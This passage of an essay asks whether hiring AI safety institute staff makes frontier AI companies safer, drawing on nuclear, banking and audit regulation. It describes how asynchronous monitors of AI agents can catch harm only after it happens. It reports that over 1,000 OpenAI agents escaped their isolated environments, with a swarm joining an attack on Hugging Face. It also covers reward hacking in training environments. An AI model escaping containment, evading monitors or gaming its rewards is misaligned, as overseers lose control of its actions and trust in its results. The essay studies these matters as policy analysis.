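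The official findings focus more on the operators' civilian training. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's training put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety and contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident. Yet the plant's candidates for operator licences had scored above the national average, and the training met the federal standard, so the standard itself allowed training that was too shallow.

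A similar incident at another plant also points to civilian training. In September 1977, Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse when its reactor lost the water supply to a steam generator and a relief valve stuck open, almost exactly as happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The crew needed about 20 minutes to work out what was wrong. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan argues that the operators at Three Mile Island followed their instructions. If civilian instructors taught the same rule about the pressuriser, Navy experience may only have reinforced it. One crew's behaviour cannot show how much each kind of training contributed.

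The operators applied a sensible rule in a situation where it was wrong, wherever they had learned it, and their good exam results gave no warning. Former institute staff could make a similar mistake. A tester who has mostly judged finished models might rely on the same tests for a half-trained model already in use inside the company, where it has access to different tools and can do different kinds of damage.

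Three Mile Island is also a reason to doubt that Navy veterans could have transformed the industry by themselves. They were already working in control rooms in the 1970s, when, by Pate's own account, American plants performed badly, so a few well-trained operators in junior jobs were clearly not enough. After the accident, veterans also took senior posts, and both INPO and the federal regulator began demanding more of the plants. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

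### Banks that hired their regulators

Banks offer a better chance to measure the effect of a hire, because investors react to news about them every day. Banks have also long hired former examiners. Ernst (2023) summarises a historical paper on early American bank supervisors, who recruited competent examiners at low pay because the examiners could expect a banking career afterwards, and the examiners then took their expertise into the banks. The paper concludes that this was closer to schooling than to capture, although the line between them was never clear.

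Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, looked for the effect in data on financial firms' executives from 2001 to 2015, identifying those who had worked for one of six American financial regulators. Their main measure of risk was idiosyncratic volatility, the part of a share price's movement that the wider market does not explain. If investors think a bank has become safer, this volatility should fall.

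In the quarter after a firm hired someone from an agency that regulated it, this volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average level. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size, partly because they paid out smaller dividends. Most of these effects were stronger for recruits from agencies that mainly supervise risk, such as the Federal Reserve, than for recruits from agencies that mainly police markets, such as the SEC. Risk did not fall in this way when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

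It would be easy to conclude that former supervisors make banks safer, but a bank may hire one because it has already decided to become safer. Suppose a regulator tells a bank to reduce its borrowing. The bank cuts its dividend and hires a former examiner to manage the change. Its shares then become less volatile, and they might have done so if the examiner had stayed at home. What researchers observe is

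change in risk after the hire = effect of the new executive + change the bank would have made anyway

and they need some way to separate the two parts.

Shive and Forster tested whether regulatory experience itself reduces a bank's risk by looking at bank chief executives who became directors of regional Federal Reserve Banks. Member banks elect some of these directors, so a bank can gain a leader with experience at a regulator without having hired one to reduce its risk. The banks' risk did not fall. This suggests that regulatory experience does little for a firm that was not looking to change, and Shive and Forster concluded that firms hire former regulators when they see a need to cut risk. The test is imperfect because these executives do not spend years examining other banks, and so learn much less than a supervisor does.

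The speed of the fall also suggests that many banks had already decided to change. A bank can cut a dividend within three months, but one new executive would struggle to change how thousands of employees lend and trade in that time. Former regulators may have more influence later. Firms that employed them were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but it is hard to know whether the recruits helped to create these or joined firms that already took risk seriously.

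On the day a firm announced one of these appointments, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% if the recruit became a director or one of the top three executives. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators favoured the firms with fewer enforcement actions or smaller fines in the two years before or after a hire, though investors' expectation of such favours may explain the rise. They could see only public actions, so they could not rule out private favours.

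The recruits had no effect at firms outside the agency's control, which is discouraging for people who hope that UK AISI's former staff will change AI companies. If general expertise in managing risk were enough, it should have helped those firms too. The recruits may have been useful mainly because they knew what their new firm's supervisor required. UK AISI's former staff know what UK AISI looks for, but no company has to meet its expectations.

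### Auditors who hired their inspectors

Even where a company has to satisfy an outside body, its new staff might improve its inspection results more than its work. Research on auditors has tested this. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit publicly traded companies. After a series of poor inspection reports in the early 2010s, the largest audit firms began hiring many of the board's staff.

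Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, asked whether these recruits made a difference. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes the method of an earlier version of the study. The researchers used LinkedIn to find 104 people who had moved from inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB to senior posts at one of the 11 largest audit firms. They compared these moves with the results of 2,361 inspections.

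Audit firms that did badly in inspections hired more former inspectors. If inspectors found about 16 deficiencies at a firm instead of nine, the firm hired roughly one extra person from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, over the next 18 months, on top of the usual one. Firms that hired more of these people later had fewer deficiencies.

The firms' results improved only in the year after the recruits arrived, which fits better with recruits training colleagues and changing procedures than with their revealing which audits the inspectors were going to check. Training and new procedures take time, while confidential information would be most useful straight away. Leaks are still a possible explanation, since federal prosecutors charged six accountants in January 2018 over a scheme to use such information to improve the audit firm KPMG's inspection results. But firms that hired people from the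 body that sets American accounting standards saw no similar improvement, which suggests that the PCAOB staff had learned something specific to inspections.

But a firm that has just had a bad inspection has other reasons to improve, and a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually bad one by chance alone. The comparison with the standard-setters does not solve this problem, because firms did not hire standard-setters in response to bad inspections.

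Hendricks and colleagues found no significant link between the number of former PCAOB staff a firm hired and improvement in its audit quality. They concluded that the recruits knew how to conduct and document audits to satisfy PCAOB reviewers, which did not necessarily make the clients' accounts more reliable.

George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) reports a more encouraging result from Jagan Krishnan, Jayanthi Krishnan and Steve Maex. They found that audit firms with former PCAOB staff had fewer clients who later needed to correct their published accounts. Among clients more likely to misstate their finances, other signs of audit quality also improved, including the accuracy of auditors' opinions on internal controls. Practitioners told the team that PCAOB staff see what works at many firms, whereas an audit partner may spend a whole career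 at one.

Both teams could be partly right. If former inspectors mainly help a firm identify its riskiest clients, the benefit would be large in a few audits but hard to detect in the average across all audits, and a statistically insignificant result does not prove that there was no effect. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the second team found fewer corrections among clients in general. However, researchers measure audit quality in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the result.

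Both teams agree that recruits from the PCAOB brought knowledge their new colleagues lacked. They disagree over whether that knowledge improved the accounts that investors read, and inspection results alone cannot settle the question. Inspectors recently reported so many fewer deficiencies at the four biggest firms that random variation would produce such a fall only once in 14,000 times, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have changed their methods or become less strict.

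An AI company could face the same confusion. Suppose it hires a former UK AISI red-teamer who knows which kinds of attack the institute usually tries. The company trains its model to resist them, and in the next test the institute takes 20 hours to break the safeguards instead of six. The model may be safer against everybody, or only against people who attack it the way UK AISI does. The institute could find out by trying attacks it had not used while the red-teamer worked there.

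### Which conditions AI companies lack

Former institute staff have skills that suit their new jobs. They have already worked with the companies' models, so they should need to adapt less than submarine officers did when they moved to nuclear power stations, although their knowledge will go out of date faster.

Former institute staff make up a much smaller share of frontier AI companies than Navy veterans did of INPO, and they hold less senior posts. To match INPO, where one employee in six was a veteran, a company with 3,000 employees would need about 500 former institute staff, several times UK AISI's entire workforce. A safety team of 60 would need only ten, so former staff could plausibly shape a team even if they could not shape a whole company. But a team's habits count for less if the executives above it do not share them. Almost all of INPO's top executives had come from the same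 Navy programme, whereas no former UK AISI researcher is publicly known to run a frontier company or to have the final decision on its launches.

The lack of an outside body with real power over AI companies matters more. Power companies, banks and audit firms all had to answer to such a body, whereas UK AISI and CAISI depend on AI companies' agreement. A company that hires from the European Union's AI Office, which is a regulator, may gain someone whose knowledge it has a legal reason to use. Insurers could also put some pressure on AI companies by charging more to those that perform badly in independent tests.

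AI companies have some of the same selfish reasons that nuclear companies had to care about each other's safety. A disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all, and there are far fewer frontier companies than the 26 that ran American reactors. But most American power companies had local monopolies in INPO's early years, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how their plants worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers and researchers, and each would worry about what a rival's experts might learn from a similar visit.

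One way to avoid this is to let people work on the other side temporarily. Maex suggested that audit regulators consider something like the SEC's fellowship for experienced accountants, which has a fixed term and set rules. UK AISI already takes people on secondment. It could also send its testers into companies for a few months, keep paying them, and have them promise not to accept a job there for a set period. This would spread their skills and bring them back to the institute. The companies would have to trust the testers with more information than they now share with UK AISI.

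A record of harm or near misses that does not come from the tests themselves would also help. Nuclear regulators can count unplanned shutdowns, and auditing researchers can count corrected accounts. INPO has surveyed safety culture at 63 American plants, and the National Research Council reports that the scores correlated significantly with unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings over the same period. An AI equivalent might count how often a company's agents got past its security controls, or how often an outsider broke safeguards that the company had approved. Researchers could then compare companies before and after they hired former institute staff, and check whether companies that hired none had improved just as much.

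## Whether safety staff keep their influence inside AI companies

Former institute staff can spread safety practice only if frontier companies act on what their safety staff tell them. Nearly all the evidence on whether they do concerns safety staff in general, not people from the institutes. None of the researchers who resigned in the best-known cases appears to have worked at a public institute. Companies also seldom explain how they reach decisions, so outsiders have to infer who argued for what from new safeguards, delayed models and resignation letters.

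### How monitoring spread

Monitoring of AI agents is probably the clearest success for safety researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted it after UK AISI began studying AI control. A second system reviews the agents' actions and passes anything suspicious to a person. As Irving notes in *Reflections on AISI*, the companies' monitors are asynchronous, so an agent does not wait for approval before it acts. This keeps the agent fast, but the monitor may detect harm only after the agent has done it.

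Former UK AISI staff can explain only part of this change. Korbak and Matthews took their experience to OpenAI, but Anthropic adopted monitors too, and nobody is publicly known to have joined its safety teams from UK AISI. Both companies could read published research on control without hiring anyone. They also needed monitors more each year, because their agents were working for longer without supervision.

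That need is probably the main reason two rivals adopted the same practice. Research gave them a tested method, and former staff may have improved OpenAI's version. Former staff would deserve more of the credit if OpenAI's monitors appeared soon after Korbak arrived and companies that had hired nobody from UK AISI took much longer to adopt them.

A company can also adopt a practice without using it everywhere. Irving wrote the essay shortly before leaving UK AISI, so OpenAI had some monitors by about mid-2026. Yet NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that over several months that year, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped from environments meant to isolate them. About 700 followed one agent into the attack on Hugging Face. Independent researchers later found other incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. Perhaps the monitors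 did not cover these agents, or perhaps nobody acted on their alarms, but in either case the people who had argued for monitoring had not secured everything they needed.

### The training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the key passage of the announcement.

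Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

It is unclear who pressed for the delay. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on it and named nobody. Critics had been pressing Anthropic to change. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

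But Amodei had already come to support slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. Safety staff may have persuaded Amodei, supplied the evidence, or simply agreed. The delay is good evidence that safety concerns can change a schedule at Anthropic, but weak evidence that employees can change one against their leaders' wishes.

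How much the delay achieved depends on its purpose. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, with help from existing models, so the run should produce a better model when it starts.

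Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The shorter wait delays automation more because it recurs with every model.

These estimates count only time and leave out any improvement in security or alignment, which was Amodei's stated purpose. Six weeks of work on a model's defences could be worthwhile even if the next dangerous capability arrived on schedule. Amodei also called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can fall behind its rivals without delaying the industry as a whole by much.

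When Anthropic announced the delay, it had just completed the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement, so the delay is a poor test of Carlsmith's worry about what Anthropic would do if the right decision badly damaged its business.

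One LessWrong reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. If so, safety staff have some influence even when nobody asks their opinion, because their employer has to assume they would notice a false promise. This influence depends on staff knowing what the company is training and being willing to speak out.

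### Other decisions, and influence through hiring

Anthropic has made greater sacrifices. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, October 2026) reports that Amodei defended the company's record by citing its decisions to hold Mythos back for four months and to turn away firms under Chinese control. No public account of such a decision in 2025 or 2026 appears to name a safety employee whose objection changed it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) judged the record mixed, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

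Staff can also influence companies before they accept a job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei reports that once a few had done so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Amodei was defending Anthropic's strategy and gave no examples, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete so hard for researchers. Mowshowitz pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice, which would mislead its rivals.

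A tester leaving UK AISI with two job offers probably has more bargaining power before signing than for some time afterwards. They could ask each company who can stop a launch, whether the safety team can repeat a test that looks wrong, and what staff may tell outside evaluators. A company that loses several candidates over the same policy has a reason to change it.

### When the people in charge already agree

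Many employees of frontier AI companies are already worried about the dangers of AI, although supporters of hiring from public institutes often picture a cautious recruit among colleagues who do not take them seriously. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of these companies in July 2026, warned that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

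They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic's delay four months later showed that a company can slow down a little on its own, but not that any company would do so for long.

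In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes many colleagues as terrified of the systems they were building. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Yet Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that companies could be breaking antitrust law if they agreed to hold back together.

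A former institute researcher who joins a frontier AI company to convince colleagues that AI is dangerous will often be telling them what they already believe. The researcher is more useful when colleagues agree about the danger but disagree about whether a particular model has a particular ability. The institutes teach researchers to run tests that can settle such disagreements, but testing cannot remove the pressure to keep up with a rival.

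### Dissolved teams and a weaker promise

Even when company leaders agree with safety staff about the danger, they still decide how many people work on it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new "superalignment" team, created to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and said that safety "has taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He then joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

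In February 2026 OpenAI broke up another group, its mission alignment team. According to Future Humanism, a website strongly critical of the companies, the team was created in 2024 to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation.

A company can dissolve a safety team but continue the team's work. The researchers may join product teams, where they see problems sooner and can fix them more easily. But they lose a manager whose main job is to argue for safety, and a budget that other managers cannot easily take. If a public institute's former staff were spread out this way, an outsider counting safety researchers might see no change, even though nobody was left to speak for them when a launch was due.

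Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did, arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. Some safety-minded people find that argument convincing, so the change does not prove that Anthropic overruled its safety staff. But an evaluator who finds that a model has crossed a risk threshold can no longer point to a firm promise and has to persuade the leadership each time, as somebody may have done before the delay in November.

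### Two ways to read a resignation

A safety researcher may resign because they tried to change the company and failed. They may also resign because they would rather give up a good job than lower their standards, and supporters hope recruits will bring that kind of commitment. The public cases differ in how well they fit each explanation.

Jan Leike's case comes closest to failed influence. He ran a team at OpenAI that had been publicly promised resources, and he left complaining about the company's priorities. Even so, his expertise was not lost, because he moved to Anthropic.

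Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic on 9 February 2026 is harder to interpret. The headline of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the warning that "the world is in peril". Future Humanism summarises the reasons Sharma and others gave that week as ethical concerns and internal pressure to deprioritise safety. This suggests that they lost some arguments inside the companies, but the summary doesn't identify any. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. News reports grouped these departures together, but ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* presents them as a protest about commercial pressure in general, and Hitzig's complaint is little evidence of how OpenAI handles catastrophic risks.

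Jacob Coxon's resignation in September fits the second reading better. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", but told Axios, as reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, of not having seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon was worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is not long to try to change a company. Leaving two months before receiving any Anthropic shares was a financial sacrifice, though Coxon still had shares in OpenAI.

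News organisations disagree about what Coxon's job was. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls Coxon a former safety researcher, while The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes a researcher in pretraining, which is capability work. If The Next Web is right, the case would show that concern about safety had reached the people who make the models more powerful, and that one of them was prepared to act on it, rather than that a safety specialist had lost influence. The Next Web adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

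Benton had left Anthropic two weeks before writing about it and was about to join METR. Josh Engels made a similar move, from Google DeepMind to independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton doubted that governments would ever restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see how fast it was moving, and wanted to show that independent checks were possible. Benton was judging where one person could do the most good, much as Irving did in leaving industry for UK AISI. The departure does not mean that Benton achieved nothing at Anthropic.

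Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered NPR's request for comment on Coxon's accusations. Amodei's September essay is the nearest thing to a reply. It appeared four days after Coxon's announcement, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) presented the two together. Amodei is unlikely to have devised a three-step plan in four days, and the essay does not cite the resignation as a reason. But a post with more than 115 million views may well have affected when the essay appeared and how many people read it. In November Amodei conceded that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes, but maintained that its record supported its strategy.

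Resigning in protest can alert people outside the company but also make the company less cautious. Suppose five people in a safety team of 20 are willing to object when a launch looks unsafe. If three of them resign and the company replaces them with people who are unwilling to object, the team still has 20 people but only two likely objectors. The public may be better informed for a few weeks, but the next launch may be easier to approve. Whether the resignations are worthwhile depends partly on whether anyone outside the company can use the warning.

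### Why numbers are not enough

A warning changes a decision only if somebody notices the problem, reports it, and persuades whoever is in charge. As a rough model,

chance of a changed decision = chance of noticing × chance of reporting × chance that managers act

where the second and third figures assume that the earlier step has happened. Suppose a safety team has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, a 50% chance of reporting it forcefully once noticed, and a 20% chance of persuading managers. The chance of a changed decision is 6%. Adding a second team just as good, which looks for flaws independently, raises the chance of noticing to 84% but the overall chance only to 8.4%. If the original team were instead protected from punishment and its chance of reporting rose to 90%, the overall figure would be 10.8%. Doubling the chance that managers act would bring it to 12%.

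The numbers are invented, and with different ones, hiring would be the better choice. A company whose managers act on every warning, but whose two testers have to check a new model each week, should hire more testers because its team is too small for its workload. But most disputes at frontier companies seem to be about the later steps.

Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety work, probably more than the number of former public institute staff at all frontier companies combined. These people know how its models are built, which should help them find flaws quickly. However, the leaders who moved them can move them back, just as OpenAI's leaders could dissolve its safety teams. Formal authority is harder to take away. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, which ordinary researchers cannot do, however many of them there are.

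Such a committee will hear about problems only if employees who dissent are protected. If the independent researchers are right that OpenAI knew of incidents it did not disclose, some employees must have known too. They may have reported the incidents through the proper channels and assumed that this was enough. Since then, the firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni has given their colleagues a reason to hesitate before speaking up. Pay can also make employees hesitate. According to Coxon, Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, so a newcomer who sees something wrong in the fifth month has to choose between waiting and giving up the shares.

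Former institute staff may find it a little easier than most to resign, since they have already lived on government pay. If UK AISI made clear that it would take them back, they could credibly threaten to resign, and a company that valued their skills would have more reason to listen before they left.

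## Whether safety expertise speeds up AI development

A former institute researcher can spend years on a company's safety team and still help make its models more powerful. A method for making models safer may also make them more useful, and the company may train its models on the kind of test the researcher learned to build. Some researchers also leave safety work and take their skills with them. Almost any improvement in safety makes AI a little easier to sell, so the size of these effects matters more than whether they exist.

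### How human feedback improved the product

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Two of its developers later worked for public institutes. Paul Christiano, now an adviser at CAISI, began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Geoffrey Irving, later UK AISI's chief scientist, started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply it to language models.

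The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text. If a user asks such a model a question, it may simply produce more questions. People therefore write examples of good answers, and the company trains the model to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. From these choices the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r. The scores should predict what people will choose:

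chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The software usually also penalises large departures from the original model, because otherwise training can produce strange, poor text that earns a high score.

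When people rate a model's answers to train it, they mark down answers that help someone commit a crime as well as answers that are muddled or miss the point. The same training can therefore make a model both safer and more useful, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended this research, arguing that more ambitious safety methods also depend on training models with human judgements and that researchers had to build the simple version to learn where it failed. He expected safety research to account for a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to make models more powerful. He also thought other researchers would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. If everyone had avoided it, he argued, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress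 might have been more sudden later.

In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by perhaps a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He was judging his own work, though, and several readers thought he was being too generous.

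One critic argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic equated this to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

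They looked for evidence in two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better, but other readers pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed its training data. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared to have had no RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially useless. Another reader thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

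Their estimates were closer than the argument suggests. Christiano thought that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra investment had brought it forward by eight to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks for the method. These are guesses, but RLHF is probably the most commercially successful method to come out of safety research, so a typical former institute researcher working on safety would presumably speed up AI development by much less.

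Christiano also wrote that the better argument against the work was that researchers motivated by safety had helped to train language models, which he thought had done more to speed up AI than RLHF had. A public institute has a similar reason to worry more about which jobs its former staff take than about the safety methods they know.

Irving was less comfortable with the trade-off. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that technical safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. Irving thought the benefits were larger in many cases, but felt uneasy about the trade-off day to day and described moving to the institute as a relief. Irving had done this work at two companies, so the account is good evidence that such work speeds up AI, though Irving did not estimate by how much.

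### Safety scores that rise with capability

When safety and capability improve together, a company can present ordinary capability gains as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often common safety benchmarks allow this.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A standard statistical technique then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score was its total under those weights:

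capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They adjusted the benchmarks so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings were identical, so the most capable model was also the safest, while −100% means that the order was reversed.

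| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Conversation that people would like (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another AI model | −42.8% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. On some of the others, more capable models scored lower.

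The correlations are weaker evidence of spillover than they may appear. More capable models make fewer factual mistakes, for example, but this doesn't show that studying those mistakes makes models more capable. The correlations are connected to spillover mainly through incentives. If managers judge a safety team by a score that rises with capability, the team's easiest way to succeed may be to do capability work.

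The results also come from older models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than those of 2026, and Ren and colleagues advised repeating the measurements as training methods change. If the pattern still holds, it is fairly reassuring about UK AISI's former staff, because the institute concentrates on dangerous abilities and resistance to attack, where a company could not improve its scores simply by building a stronger model.

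Ren and colleagues also described "safety by association", in which people tend to count research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even when it would otherwise be considered capability research. A former government tester could unintentionally lead people to see a project as safety work in this way.

### Tests that companies can train on

A company can turn a test into training material if software can mark the answers. Barber and Denain explained how this works in a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, after gathering the views of 18 people who build or use such material.

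The company gives a model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a simulated computer, called an environment, on which to do it. The model attempts the task many times, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make the more successful approaches more likely. If the company only wants to test the model, it records the scores and skips the adjustment. One employee of a firm that builds environments estimated that customers requested them for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

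A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, because the training software works by comparing them. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of completing a hacking task would succeed about six times in 64, which is enough. Testers at an institute often want tasks at the edge of a model's ability because those reveal the most about it, and such tasks are also good for training.

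Companies now spend heavily on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Single tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Anthropic and xAI have also advertised jobs building environments in-house.

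The market kept growing in 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to greater spending on reinforcement learning, which uses these environments. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported that the company raised the money in July to build environments that both train and test AI agents, with backers including people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Two days later, Riley (2026) reported an acquisition in the same business, in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes measuring the frontier of AI and using the results to improve models. Mercor sells this service, so it has an interest in presenting measurement and improvement as closely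 linked, but its customers include the leading AI companies.

People who build evaluations have the skills this industry wants. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people for the work were probably those who had created benchmarks that others used. Buyers worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a program might find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. An evaluator who has learned to work out from logs why a score is too low could also notice when a score is too high.

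That skill could be worth more to a company than the tasks the evaluator writes. Suppose a former institute evaluator writes 200 tasks a year, worth $2,000 each. The total, $400,000, is 0.04% of the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending. If the evaluator instead checked 10,000 tasks and found that 5% reward cheating, the company could remove those 500 tasks before training. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so removing them would save about $1.2 million. It would also improve safety by stopping the model from learning to cheat on them.

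A company has less reason to train on many of a public institute's tests, because few customers would pay for a model that is better at planning an anthrax attack. Hacking tests are different, because finding a flaw in a network uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing software. No company is publicly known to have trained a model on UK AISI's private tests, and doing so would make those tests useless as a measure of danger.

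People who build training environments can also use UK AISI's published Inspect toolkit, and preventing staff from joining companies would not change that. The institute could keep its most valuable tasks private, but outside researchers would then find its results harder to check.

### The move from Epoch AI to Mechanize

The clearest example of people moving from measuring AI to making it more capable comes from Epoch AI. In April 2025, three former Epoch staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu (an Epoch co-founder) and Ege Erdil, announced that they had founded Mechanize. Epoch is a private nonprofit, not a public safety institute, so the case shows that people with similar skills can make this move but is weak evidence of how often institute staff do.

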